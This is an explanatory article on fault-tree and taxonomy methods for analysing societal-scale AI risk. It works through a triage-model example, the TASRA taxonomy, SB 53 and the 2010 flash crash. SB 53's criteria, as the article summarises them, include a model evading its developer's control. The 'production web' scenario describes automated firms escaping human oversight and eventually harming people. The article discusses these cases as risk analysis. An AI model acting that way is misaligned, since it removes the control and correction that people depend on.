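# Top-Down Decomposition and Taxonomies of Societal-Scale AI Risk

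## What does it mean to decompose risk from the top down?

Top-down decomposition analyses risk by starting from an outcome people want to avoid and dividing it, step by step, into smaller parts. It was developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries of the mid-twentieth century, where engineers needed to know how a reactor or an aircraft could fail. AI researchers have since applied it to society-wide harm from AI, which is much less clearly defined. *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI* (Critch and Russell, 2023) divides such harms into six types according to who is accountable for them. Other analysts divide the same harms by their causes, or by who is responsible for preventing them. The branches in the resulting diagrams therefore represent different things, even though the diagrams look much alike, with one box at the top and branches below.

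### Hazard, harm, risk and top event

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a pan of hot oil on a kitchen stove. The harm would be burns, or the loss of the house. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, a definition that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes from the international safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. The pan carries little risk while a cook stands next to it and much more once the cook has gone to bed, although the hazard is the same. A top-down analysis starts from an undesired outcome called the top event, for example "a fire spreads from the kitchen to the rest of the house". The analyst chooses the top event, and a vague choice ("something goes wrong in the kitchen") makes the rest of the analysis vague too.

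People often confuse hazard with risk when they talk about AI. A model that can write working attack software is a hazard. Whether anyone is harmed depends on who gets the model, what they target and how good the defences are. The chain of steps from hazard to harm is called a risk pathway. Touzet and colleagues object that most published attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do. In their view, a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate.

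### Working down and working up

The analyst reasons backwards from the top event. The fire spreads only if the oil ignites and nobody puts it out in time. Nobody puts it out if the house is empty, or if everyone is asleep and the smoke alarm doesn't sound. The alarm doesn't sound if its battery is flat. Engineers call this reasoning deductive, and its standard form is the fault tree, a diagram that traces the top event back to combinations of causes.

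Bottom-up analysis works in the opposite direction, from causes to outcomes. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and trace the effects upwards. For example, a flat battery could silence an alarm, leaving a sleeping family without warning. An event tree starts from a single initiating event, such as the oil catching fire, and branches according to whether each safeguard works or fails. Analysts commonly combine the methods, using an event tree to lay out the possible sequences and fault trees to work out how each safeguard could fail.

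Another bottom-up method is to collect cases and group them. The largest such collection for AI is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues compiled. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts that uses the repository's categories, reports that the repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, sorted into 24 groups.

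Each direction has its own limitation. A catalogue can only include risks that somebody has already written down. A part-by-part analysis needs a list of parts with known ways of failing, and no such list exists for AI models. Touzet and colleagues explain that a model's internal logic comes from an optimisation procedure that fits billions of numbers to data, rather than from developers assembling components that they designed and understand individually. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that engineers can specify and bound failure modes in advance in nuclear power and aerospace, but not for general-purpose systems operating in open-ended environments.

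Much of the appeal of starting at the top is that an analyst can name the outcome to avoid without knowing anything about the model's internals. But this advantage probably lasts only for the first few levels, because the analyst eventually has to list particular causes, and that requires knowledge of the internals.

### Three hierarchies that look alike

Suppose one company builds an AI model that advises emergency departments on triage, the decision about which patients to treat first. Within two years, most of the hospitals in a country have adopted it. But the model underrates the urgency of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in elderly patients. Nurses see a low score, the patients wait, and some die who would otherwise have lived. The extra deaths look like bad luck in any one hospital, so there are thousands across the country before anyone connects them.

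An analyst can put this case into a hierarchy in three ways.

A classification tree is a sequence of questions that sorts each case into one category according to the kind of harm involved. For a health care product that harmed patients, the questions are whether anyone intended to hurt them (no), whether the company expected the product to have a large effect on the country's health care (yes), and whether it expected that effect to be dangerous (no). These answers lead to a final category, or leaf, with a label such as "a product meant to do good that turned out harmful". Each case follows exactly one path down the tree, and the other branches are irrelevant to it.

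A causal tree breaks an event into the conditions that would have to hold for it to happen. Its top event might be "thousands of patients die because hospitals treat them too late". For this to happen, the model must score urgent cases too low, staff must act on the scores, and nobody must notice the pattern until it has spread. Each condition divides again. The model might score badly because its training records contained too few elderly patients with sepsis, or because a later update broke something that used to work. Staff might follow the score because the department is overcrowded, or because management has told them to. Several branches of this tree have to hold at once, which never happens in a classification tree. It is important to identify which conditions are jointly necessary, because removing any one of them prevents the top event.

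In a control hierarchy, the branches represent authority and show who must prevent the harm. A regulator oversees the company and the hospitals. The company controls what the model does and when it changes. Hospital managers decide how much weight to give the scores, and nurses make decisions about individual patients. Instructions flow down, and reports ought to flow back up. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for examining such arrangements. The analyst models the system as nested control loops and looks for unsafe control actions, such as a manager's order that nurses may not overrule the score. Touzet and colleagues recommend it for hazards that arise from interactions even when no component has failed. The hospital case has such a hazard, because each hospital may report its deaths correctly to its own board while the company sees only its own logs, so nobody who could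 spot the national pattern receives the figures.

Mixing the three leads to errors. The category "harmful by mistake", for example, doesn't identify a cause that an engineer could repair. A place in the control hierarchy doesn't settle who caused the harm either, since a regulator can be answerable for missing a flaw it had no part in creating. Critch and Russell invite some confusion when they introduce their classification tree by analogy with fault trees. They describe a fault tree as a diagram whose branches test conditions, so that the leaves cover every possible circumstance as long as the branches at each point are logically complete. That description fits their own tree well but fits the usual fault tree less well, because the branches of a usual fault tree are contributing causes, several of which may have to occur together. The habit of checking at every division that nothing has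 been left out does carry over from fault trees.

### Developers and deployers

The control hierarchy in the hospital case has two levels that appear in almost every discussion of AI accountability. The developer, here the company, builds the AI model or system. The deployer, here the hospitals, uses the system in its own activities.

Sources use "developer" and "deployer" differently, which can cause confusion. Saeri and colleagues distinguish developers who create general-purpose models from those who create specialised systems for one industry. If the triage company had built its product on another firm's general-purpose model, the case would have one developer of each kind. Their definition of a deployer is also wider, since it includes firms that build AI into products for customers, so the triage company could count as a deployer too. The nurses would be "users" and the patients "affected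 stakeholders". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute. Under that definition, the triage company becomes the deployer when it supplies the hospitals. Critch and Russell use neither term and refer instead to an AI technology's "creators", which leaves open how responsibility divides between the people who built a system and those who chose to rely on it.

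### Exhaustive, exclusive and useful

A taxonomy is exhaustive if every case falls into at least one category, and its categories are mutually exclusive if no case falls into more than one. Sorting cases by a yes-or-no question guarantees both properties, provided that the question has a definite answer for every case. Critch and Russell fault Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy for sorting harms by what a system's creators intended. When several systems from different makers interact, there may be no single intention, which leaves the question without a definite answer and the case without a category.

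Mutually exclusive categories are hard to achieve. Saeri and colleagues chose the repository's 24 categories partly because its compilers had designed them to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, but they concede that the categories overlap in practice. An AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and the compilers filed each risk where it fitted best. The triage model could go under at least three headings: unequal performance across groups, lack of robustness, and overreliance. This overlap doesn't matter in a checklist, but it is a serious defect for anyone who wants to count harms or add up probabilities, because the same deaths would be counted more than once.

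A taxonomy can cover every harm, put each one in only one category, and still be worthless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. If the first misjudged patient in the triage disaster came in on the 17th, the disaster would be a prime-day harm, but knowing that would not help the hospital, the company or the regulator. Critch and Russell therefore consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. This test is sensible but much harder to apply than a check for completeness, which takes only logic, because people have to use a taxonomy to find out whether it helps.

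### How large is "societal-scale"?

The box at the top of these trees also needs a definition. Critch and Russell separate harm to individuals from harm to an entire society. They find a similar distinction in the 2022 draft of an AI risk management framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which listed harm to individuals separately from harm to society and harm to systems such as finance or global supply chains. Societal-scale harm is therefore harm to a whole society or its systems or, they add, harm to individuals and groups that is "sufficiently widespread". The triage deaths would qualify as widespread harm to individuals, but the definition doesn't specify how many deaths are enough.

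Later documents do give numbers, but for "catastrophic" harm or risk, which is a related but slightly different idea. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts rated severity on a five-level scale across ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure (example) |
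|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Brief local power cut |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Hospitals unable to function |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide internet blackout |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Several countries without power |

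The triage case is "severe" in the first column because thousands of people die, but it rates very low in the last column because the hospitals keep running throughout.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge flaws in their scale. They first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion now falls between two levels. They also doubt that harms in different columns are equally severe at the same level. A permanent authoritarian regime counts as catastrophic alongside a million deaths, but it may be closer to a hundred million. A million deaths is also a low threshold compared with the 800 million used in an earlier forecasting tournament by Karger and colleagues.

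SB 53, which California enacted on 29 September 2025, sets a far lower threshold than the Delphi study's million deaths. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier version of the bill put the figure at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The statute also restricts how harm can arise. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed it; or evaded the control of its developer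 or user.

The triage model does none of these. The deaths it causes also build up over many separate decisions in many hospitals, so they are hard to describe as one incident. California's definition of catastrophic risk would therefore exclude this failure, even though it kills thousands of people and Critch and Russell's definition could well cover it. California's definition could still include a single AI-assisted chemical attack that kills 51 people.

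## How does a fault tree work?

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962, under a US Air Force contract, to study the launch control system of the Minuteman I nuclear missile. Boeing and the defence contractor Avco extended the method to the whole of the Minuteman II over the next two years, and Boeing began using it to design civil aircraft around 1966. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, report that three fault trees gave a complete overview of the Minuteman system. Their starting points were an inadvertent programmed launch, accidental ignition of the motor and a "fault launch".

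The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study (1975) was, according to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. The commission began teaching the method to its staff and contractors that year, and the course grew into the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). NASA was slower to accept the method. An early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home that the agency stopped making such estimates until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

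### Choosing the top event and the boundary

The analyst first describes the top event precisely enough that anyone could tell whether it had happened. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a cooling system that needs two of its three pumps to run for 12 hours, so its top event is that two pumps fail to start or to keep running for that long. Vesely and colleagues warn that a top event can be too general, but also so specific that it leaves too much out. In the hospital case, "the health service fails its patients" would be too general, and "one hospital treats one patient two hours late" too specific. A workable top event is "within two years of its release, a flaw in the triage model causes thousands of deaths".

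The analyst then draws a boundary around the system. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this choice with a telephone on a desk. If the complaint is that the bell is too quiet, the system can be little more than the telephone. If the line crackles, the system has to include the cables outside and perhaps the exchange. The analyst also chooses how much detail to include and what period to cover.

The analyst must also state the conditions assumed at the edge of the system. The tree for the hospital case will include the developer, the hospitals and whoever oversees them. The analyst will assume that most hospitals have adopted the model and that their staff follow its scores. Staff might ignore the scores, so assuming they follow them makes the tree simpler but the final probability somewhat too high.

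### Asking for the immediate causes

The analyst works backwards from the top event in the smallest possible steps. Suppose no water comes out of a tap. The immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. If no water is reaching it, the analyst moves to the next valve upstream and looks for the immediate causes there. Starting with "the water company has turned off the supply" could lead the analyst to overlook the valve because, as Stamatelatos and colleagues point out, it skips several steps.

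At each step, the analyst joins the causes with a logic gate. An AND gate means that the event above it happens only if all the events below it happen. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

The flaw in the triage model kills thousands of people only if hospitals put a flawed model into use and nobody withdraws it in time. Both have to happen, so an AND gate joins them. Hospitals put a flawed model into use if the developer releases it and their own checks miss the flaw, which is another AND. Nobody withdraws the model in time if nobody collects reports across hospitals, so that the pattern stays invisible, or if nobody has the authority to withdraw it. Either is enough, so these two go under an OR gate. The finished tree looks like this:

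- **Top event:** a flaw in the triage model causes thousands of deaths (AND)
  - Hospitals put a flawed model into use (AND)
    - **D:** the developer releases a serious flaw
    - **E:** the hospitals' checks miss it
  - Nobody withdraws the model in time (OR)
    - **F1:** nobody collects reports across hospitals
    - **F2:** nobody has authority to withdraw the model

D, E, F1 and F2 are basic events, which the analyst doesn't divide further. The analyst could ask why the developer released the flaw, but Stamatelatos and colleagues advise stopping at the level where the best failure data exist. They quote a saying in the field, "too much detail, too much uncertainty". If a branch matters little, or if nobody has the information to develop it, the analyst marks it with a diamond, the symbol for an undeveloped event.

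Vesely and colleagues also have a "no miracles" rule, which forbids the analyst from counting on lucky accidents. A computer crash might take the flawed triage model offline before it does much damage, but the analyst has to assume the computers keep working.

### What the gates mean

The events below an AND gate together cause the event above it, while the events below an OR gate, as Vesely and colleagues stress, are more specific versions of the event above it. For example, a valve that has failed closed may have done so because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test that left it shut. "The valve is closed because of human error" is one version of "the valve is closed", not a cause of it.

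An OR gate in a fault tree divides an event into kinds, much as a taxonomy divides harms into kinds, although the kinds under an OR gate may overlap. A fault tree with only OR gates would therefore be little more than a list of ways for the top event to happen.

A small mistake with the gates can change the meaning of the whole tree. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. It has four branches: AI generates convincing fakes AND human oversight fails to detect them OR AI delivers them to persuadable voters OR recommendation algorithms amplify them. Because the sketch has no brackets, it could mean that the fakes are always necessary, along with any one of the other three conditions. It could also mean that amplification by an algorithm alone is enough to destabilise an election, which is much less plausible. An analyst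 has to decide which reading is correct before using the tree in a calculation.

### Reducing the tree to minimal cut sets

Engineers next rewrite the tree as an equation in Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements, with a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR. The hospital tree becomes:

Top event = D · E · (F1 + F2)

Multiplying out the brackets works as it does in ordinary algebra:

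Top event = (D · E · F1) + (D · E · F2)

Each bracket is now a minimal cut set, a set of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. The hospital tree has two, {D, E, F1} and {D, E, F2}. The set {D, E, F1, F2} would also cause the disaster, but it isn't minimal because either F1 or F2 could be removed and the disaster would still happen.

Stamatelatos and colleagues note that a problem has many correct fault trees, all logically equivalent, so two analysts may draw trees that look different and still agree. Comparing their cut sets is a better test of agreement than comparing the drawings.

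Cut sets are useful even without any numbers. A cut set with only one event is a single point of failure, because that event alone can cause the top event. The hospital tree has none, since at least three things have to go wrong. Engineers can also look for the smallest sets of events they would have to prevent to rule out the top event. In the hospital tree, these are {D}, {E} and {F1, F2}. A perfect release process would be enough, and so would perfect checks in the hospitals. A national reporting system would be enough only if somebody also had the authority to act on its reports.

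### Calculating the probability

If two events are independent, meaning that one makes the other neither more nor less likely, the formulas for the gates are:

- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The OR formula subtracts the last term because adding the two probabilities counts twice the cases where both events happen. For more than two independent events, it is easier to calculate the probability that none of them happens and subtract it from one.

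The probabilities below are invented for illustration and cover the two years after the model's release.

| Basic event | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| D: the developer releases a serious flaw | 0.10 |
| E: the hospitals' checks miss it | 0.20 |
| F1: nobody collects reports across hospitals | 0.30 |
| F2: nobody has authority to withdraw the model | 0.10 |

The chance that nobody withdraws the model in time is 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.37. The chance that the developer releases a flaw and the hospitals miss it is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Multiplying the two gives 0.0074, or about 1 in 135.

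Large trees can have thousands of cut sets, so engineers usually take a shortcut called the rare-event approximation. They calculate the probability of each minimal cut set and add up the results:

P(top event) ≈ P(D · E · F1) + P(D · E · F2) = 0.006 + 0.002 = 0.008

This is about 8% too high, because it double-counts the 0.0006 chance that all four events happen. The approximation never gives a lower probability than the exact formula, so it is a cautious choice. It works best when every basic event is unlikely, and Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest probabilities below 0.1. Not all of the probabilities in the hospital example are that low.

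Engineers can avoid double counting with a binary decision diagram, which takes the basic events in order and splits the possibilities into cases that can't overlap. Here, either D, E and F1 all happen (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006), or D, E and F2 happen without F1 (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.0014). The sum is 0.0074, the exact answer.

### Finding out which events matter most

The probability of the top event is often less useful than knowing where to intervene. Birnbaum importance, which takes its name from the statistician Zygmunt Birnbaum, is the change in the top event's probability as one basic event goes from impossible to certain:

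Importance of X = P(top event if X is certain) − P(top event if X is impossible)

The probability of disaster is 0.20 × 0.37 = 0.074 if the developer is certain to release a flaw and zero if it never releases one, so the importance of D is 0.074.

Stamatelatos and colleagues describe two related measures. One is how far the top event's probability would fall if engineers prevented a basic event, and the other is how far it would rise if that basic event were certain. Their sum is the Birnbaum importance.

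| Basic event | Birnbaum importance | Fall if prevented | Rise if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: flaw released | 0.074 | 0.0074 | 0.0666 |
| E: checks miss it | 0.037 | 0.0074 | 0.0296 |
| F1: no reports collected | 0.018 | 0.0054 | 0.0126 |
| F2: no authority to withdraw | 0.014 | 0.0014 | 0.0126 |

The measures can suggest different priorities. By Birnbaum importance, releasing a flaw matters twice as much as missing it, so cutting the developer's failure rate by one percentage point reduces the risk twice as much as cutting the hospitals' rate by one point. But halving either rate halves the risk, and it may be much easier to get the hospitals from 20% to 10% than to get the developer from 10% to 5%.

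The two failures of oversight have similar Birnbaum scores, but collecting reports would remove 73% of the risk, while creating an authority to withdraw the model would remove only 19%. Doing both would remove all of it, including the 8% from cases where both the reports and the authority are absent, which neither reform could prevent alone.

Engineers use such rankings to decide where to spend money. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events in a tree contribute significantly to the top event. They also report that, in some applications, organisations have used fault trees to cut their resource use by as much as 40% without making the top event more likely.

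### When safeguards fail together

These calculations assume that the basic events are independent. That is reasonable for the hospitals' checks if each hospital tests the model on its own patients' records. But testing is expensive, and a busy hospital might accept the developer's test results instead. If the developer's tests had shown the flaw, the developer would probably have fixed it, so the results that reach the hospitals are likely to look fine when the model is dangerous.

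For events that depend on each other, the AND formula needs a conditional probability, written P(B | A), the probability of B given that A has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If the hospitals' checks missed 90% of the flaws that the developer releases, instead of 20%, the probability of disaster would be 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.37 = 0.0333, 4.5 times higher than before. The tree and its cut sets would stay the same. If the hospitals relied on the developer completely, E would follow from D every time and could drop out of the tree. The minimal cut sets would then be {D, F1} and {D, F2}, and the country would have one fewer safeguard than its officials believed.

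This is an example of common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail together. Stamatelatos and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using three identical components that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a billion. If 1% of failures instead come from a shared cause, such as a manufacturing defect, the chance of losing all three this way is 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Adding a fourth identical component would barely help, because the same defect would disable it too.

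Real common causes can be mundane. In one example, engineers installed several check valves backwards, and nobody noticed because nobody tested them afterwards.

A standard way to include a common cause in a fault tree is to add it as a separate basic event under an OR gate, next to the branch where the components fail independently. The simplest way to estimate its probability is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause (1% in the example above). The multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models also distinguish failures that affect two components from failures that affect three or more. All these models need data on past failures, or at least a good guess.

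Dependence can also lower the risk. If every country that has nobody with authority to withdraw the model also has nobody collecting reports, the chance that at least one of these is missing falls from 0.37 to 0.30, because the two problems now occur in the same countries. The original probability of disaster then falls from 0.0074 to 0.006. When events tend to happen together, the output of an AND gate becomes more likely and the output of an OR gate less likely. An analyst who ignores dependence still can't assume that the errors will cancel out, because safeguards usually sit under AND gates. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between events.

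### What the method assumes

A fault tree includes only the causes that its authors thought of. Vesely and colleagues say that a tree is not exhaustive and covers only the faults the analyst finds most credible. One remedy is to compare the tree with records of past failures and ask why any are missing from it. This is harder for AI because the records are short and omit failures that nobody noticed. Jackson and colleagues point out that large language models can fail in ways that mask the errors in their output.

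Missing causes make the final probability too low, sometimes far too low. Vesely and colleagues describe a system whose hardware has a one in a million chance of being out of action in a given month. But engineers also shut the system down for five minutes each month to check it, which makes it unavailable about one ten-thousandth of the time. An analyst who considered only the hardware would therefore underestimate the system's unavailability by a factor of about 100. Stamatelatos and colleagues call probabilities of 1 in a billion or lower "fictitious", because the analyst has generally overlooked a likelier route to the top event.

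The method also assumes that the system's boundary and design are fixed. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a fault tree as a snapshot of a system at one time. A single failure can make the snapshot out of date. Vesely and colleagues remark that a four-engine aircraft with one dead engine is in effect a new system, because it lands differently. Engineers therefore build a separate tree for each phase of a mission and repeat the analysis after a design change. A triage model updated monthly would need a new analysis each month, which few hospitals or developers would pay for.

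Every event in an ordinary fault tree either happens or doesn't, so the tree can't directly represent a valve that is half open. Similarly, the triage model might underrate sepsis slightly or severely, and someone has to decide how much underrating counts as a "serious flaw". Analysts can handle some differences of degree by building several trees with different top events. For a crewed spacecraft, they may build separate trees for loss of the mission, the vehicle and the crew.

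Feedback between components can make a fault tree circular. For example, a spacecraft's controller sends commands to an engine, and the engine sends signals back. If the analyst lists each one's failure as a cause of the other's, the controller ends up causing its own failure. Analysts usually cut the loop by including in the controller's tree only those engine failures that begin inside the engine.

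Cutting the loop works well enough when one part breaks and disables another, but badly when nothing breaks and each pass through the loop makes the problem slightly worse. Suppose the triage company retrains its model on hospital records. Elderly patients with low scores get less attention, so doctors diagnose fewer of them with sepsis, and the next version of the model learns that sepsis is rare among the elderly. No basic event in the tree corresponds to this gradual decline. STPA, the analysis of control loops from the previous section, suits such cases better.

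Ordinary gates also ignore the order in which events happen. Vesely and colleagues describe an early battle in the American Civil War in which General Beauregard sent one of his officers a message and then two amended versions, each by a different messenger. All three messengers arrived, but in the wrong order, which had bad consequences for the battle. A tree that recorded only whether each messenger arrived would show no problem.

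A "priority AND" gate, which requires its events to happen in a given sequence, handles the simplest cases. Dynamic fault trees add gates for spare parts that start working only when another part fails, and for components that stop working when something they depend on fails. For example, a backup pump may need a switch to turn it on. If the switch breaks before the main pump fails, the backup can't start, but if it breaks once the backup is already running, it does no harm. To calculate the probability of failures that depend on order, engineers can convert the tree into a Markov model, which follows a system as it moves from one state to another over time. These models can become very large, because ten components that can each be working or broken already have 1,024 possible combinations.

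These handbooks have no comparable extension for errors of commission, in which a person does something harmful that nobody foresaw. Forgetting to open a valve is one identifiable omission, but an operator could do an almost unlimited number of wrong things instead. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore advise analysts not to model errors of commission. In the hospital case, the fault tree would then leave out a manager who forbids nurses to overrule the model's scores, unless the analyst happened to think of it. This gap probably matters more for AI than for valves and pumps, because people can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never imagined.

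## How does the Critch and Russell taxonomy sort harms by accountability?

TASRA starts from a top event, as a fault tree does, in which AI technology causes harm on a societal scale. Critch and Russell then ask five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology. Each "yes" leads to the next question, until a "no" ends the questioning and places the harm in a leaf of the tree.

| Question | Leaf if the answer is "no" |
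|---|---|
| 1. Is one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| 2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| 3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| 4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference |
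| 5. Are they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization |

If all five answers are "yes", the leaf is state weaponization. Critch and Russell number the leaves Types 1 to 6 in this order.

The triage disaster counts as "worse than expected" at the third question, because the company expected a large effect but no danger. With the same model, flaw and patients, the deaths would be "bigger than expected" if the company had thought that only a few clinics would ever use the model. They would fall under "willful indifference" if it had known that elderly patients were at risk and sold the model anyway.

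### Harm with nobody in particular to answer for it

Critch and Russell compare the first leaf, diffusion of responsibility, to a tragedy of the commons, in which people acting in their own interest together ruin something they share. In their story "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about a person using public and purchasable data. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and each arrest seems to confirm the prediction. Courts try to ban the algorithm but struggle to make a case against the use of public information.

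That cycle disadvantages one part of society. Critch and Russell argue that something similar could happen to everyone, and they tell a second story, "The Production Web", to explain how.

### The production web

AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into "management assistants", software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and it soon replaces managers at many levels, sometimes even chief executives. One firm builds an engineering version that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people.

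For a while, nearly everybody benefits. Goods get cheaper, average quality of life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Companies that keep human workers can't match their rivals' prices, so almost every company eventually automates completely or closes. Automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight begin to trade with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together, these companies need nothing from other businesses and form a closed loop of production and consumption, which Critch and Russell call a production web.

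Each company in the web pursues a mix of profit, size, market share and status, goals its software learned by imitating human business leaders. Auditors learn little because the companies leave no paper trail that people can easily read. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are doing harm, people depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen start to run out. In the best ending, people shut the web down and endure decades of hardship, possibly with famine. In the worst, they go to war with the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

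Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI technology spreads during a period when it is helping its users.
2. People gradually hand control to AI systems, because competition favours companies that automate their own work and that prefer to deal with other automated companies.
3. People can't agree on when, or by how much, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the loop has closed, the companies have no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and they eventually do harm.

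Critch and Russell offer comparisons for readers who doubt that an industry could threaten the society that built it. Colonies that once depended on a home country have grown strong enough to revolt against it. Governments find the fossil fuel industry very hard to regulate, although people created it. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. These examples make dependence easy to imagine, but they give little evidence of how likely the rest of the story is, since oil companies still have human managers who need breathable air.

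*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) contains several versions of this story that predate the taxonomy. In one version software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third the banks automate to keep up with their customers. All of them end with human extinction. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to hold back one person.

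If Critch is right, finding and reforming the responsible company wouldn't help much, because a competitor would take over its part in the process. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure, create ways for companies to cooperate, and give individual AI systems strong preferences against harming people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story with more attention to how ordinary each decision would seem. In its version, no company plans to automate fully. Each one improves one department at a time, and promises to keep a "human in the loop" lose their meaning once they start to cost money.

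The step from a closed loop to harm is the hardest to accept. If each company's software served its owners well, it would presumably warn them that the water was running out. Concern for people needn't be a large handicap in business either. Suppose one company reinvests all its profits, while another spends 5% of them on human welfare and reinvests the rest at the same rate of return. By the time the first has grown 1,000-fold, the second has grown about 700-fold, so it has fallen behind but survived. The story is more convincing if the owners have told their software to act faster than they can check, because their rivals have done the same and no board dares to slow down alone. The outcome then depends mostly on the third step, and on whether governments that could force everyone to slow down would fail to do so.

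Critch and Russell propose three remedies for harms of this type. The first is to regulate algorithms the way governments regulate food and drugs. They chose food because a trace of lead in one meal does no noticeable harm, but years of such meals can damage a population's mental health without any individual being able to detect the cause. The second is to have one or more institutions monitor how algorithms interact worldwide and check that people can still shut them down. The third is a new technical discipline for describing how an algorithm fits into its social surroundings, perhaps starting from Unified Modeling Language, a notation engineers use to diagram IT systems.

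Computing power could serve as a simpler trigger for oversight. Critch and Russell cite Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, who suggested in testimony to the US Senate in April 2023 that companies should have to report computing clusters with more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters. Such reports would identify large developers but wouldn't reveal a harmful pattern among thousands of small ones, so Critch and Russell also want somebody to look at the whole system.

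### The flash crash of 2010

Critch and Russell place one real event under diffusion of responsibility, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted, and the US stock market lost more than $1 trillion within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage.

Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and reported their results in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). In a passage that Mother Jones (2010) quoted, the staff write that the market was already nervous about the Greek debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., a large investor began to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however little time it took. High-frequency traders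 bought the contracts and, with few other buyers around, sold them back and forth to one another. Euromoney's *Securities trading* calls this a "hot-potato" effect. It was dangerous because the program sold in proportion to volume, so it would sell faster when traders passed the same contracts around.

Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit", a conclusion that fits the first leaf. But others did name culprits, and the crash would belong in a different place in the taxonomy for each one.

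The press widely identified the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which said it hadn't intended to disrupt the market (CNNMoney, 2010). If its program is the technology in question, then one company was accountable and didn't expect a major impact, so the crash counts as "bigger than expected". Daly took a similar view in *The Telltale Trade*, denying that the cause was systemic and blaming an ill-timed trade by someone who didn't know how few buyers there were. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data company Nanex, told Euromoney that the fund's program was a red herring. He blamed a trader who had bought 3,000 of the contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds.

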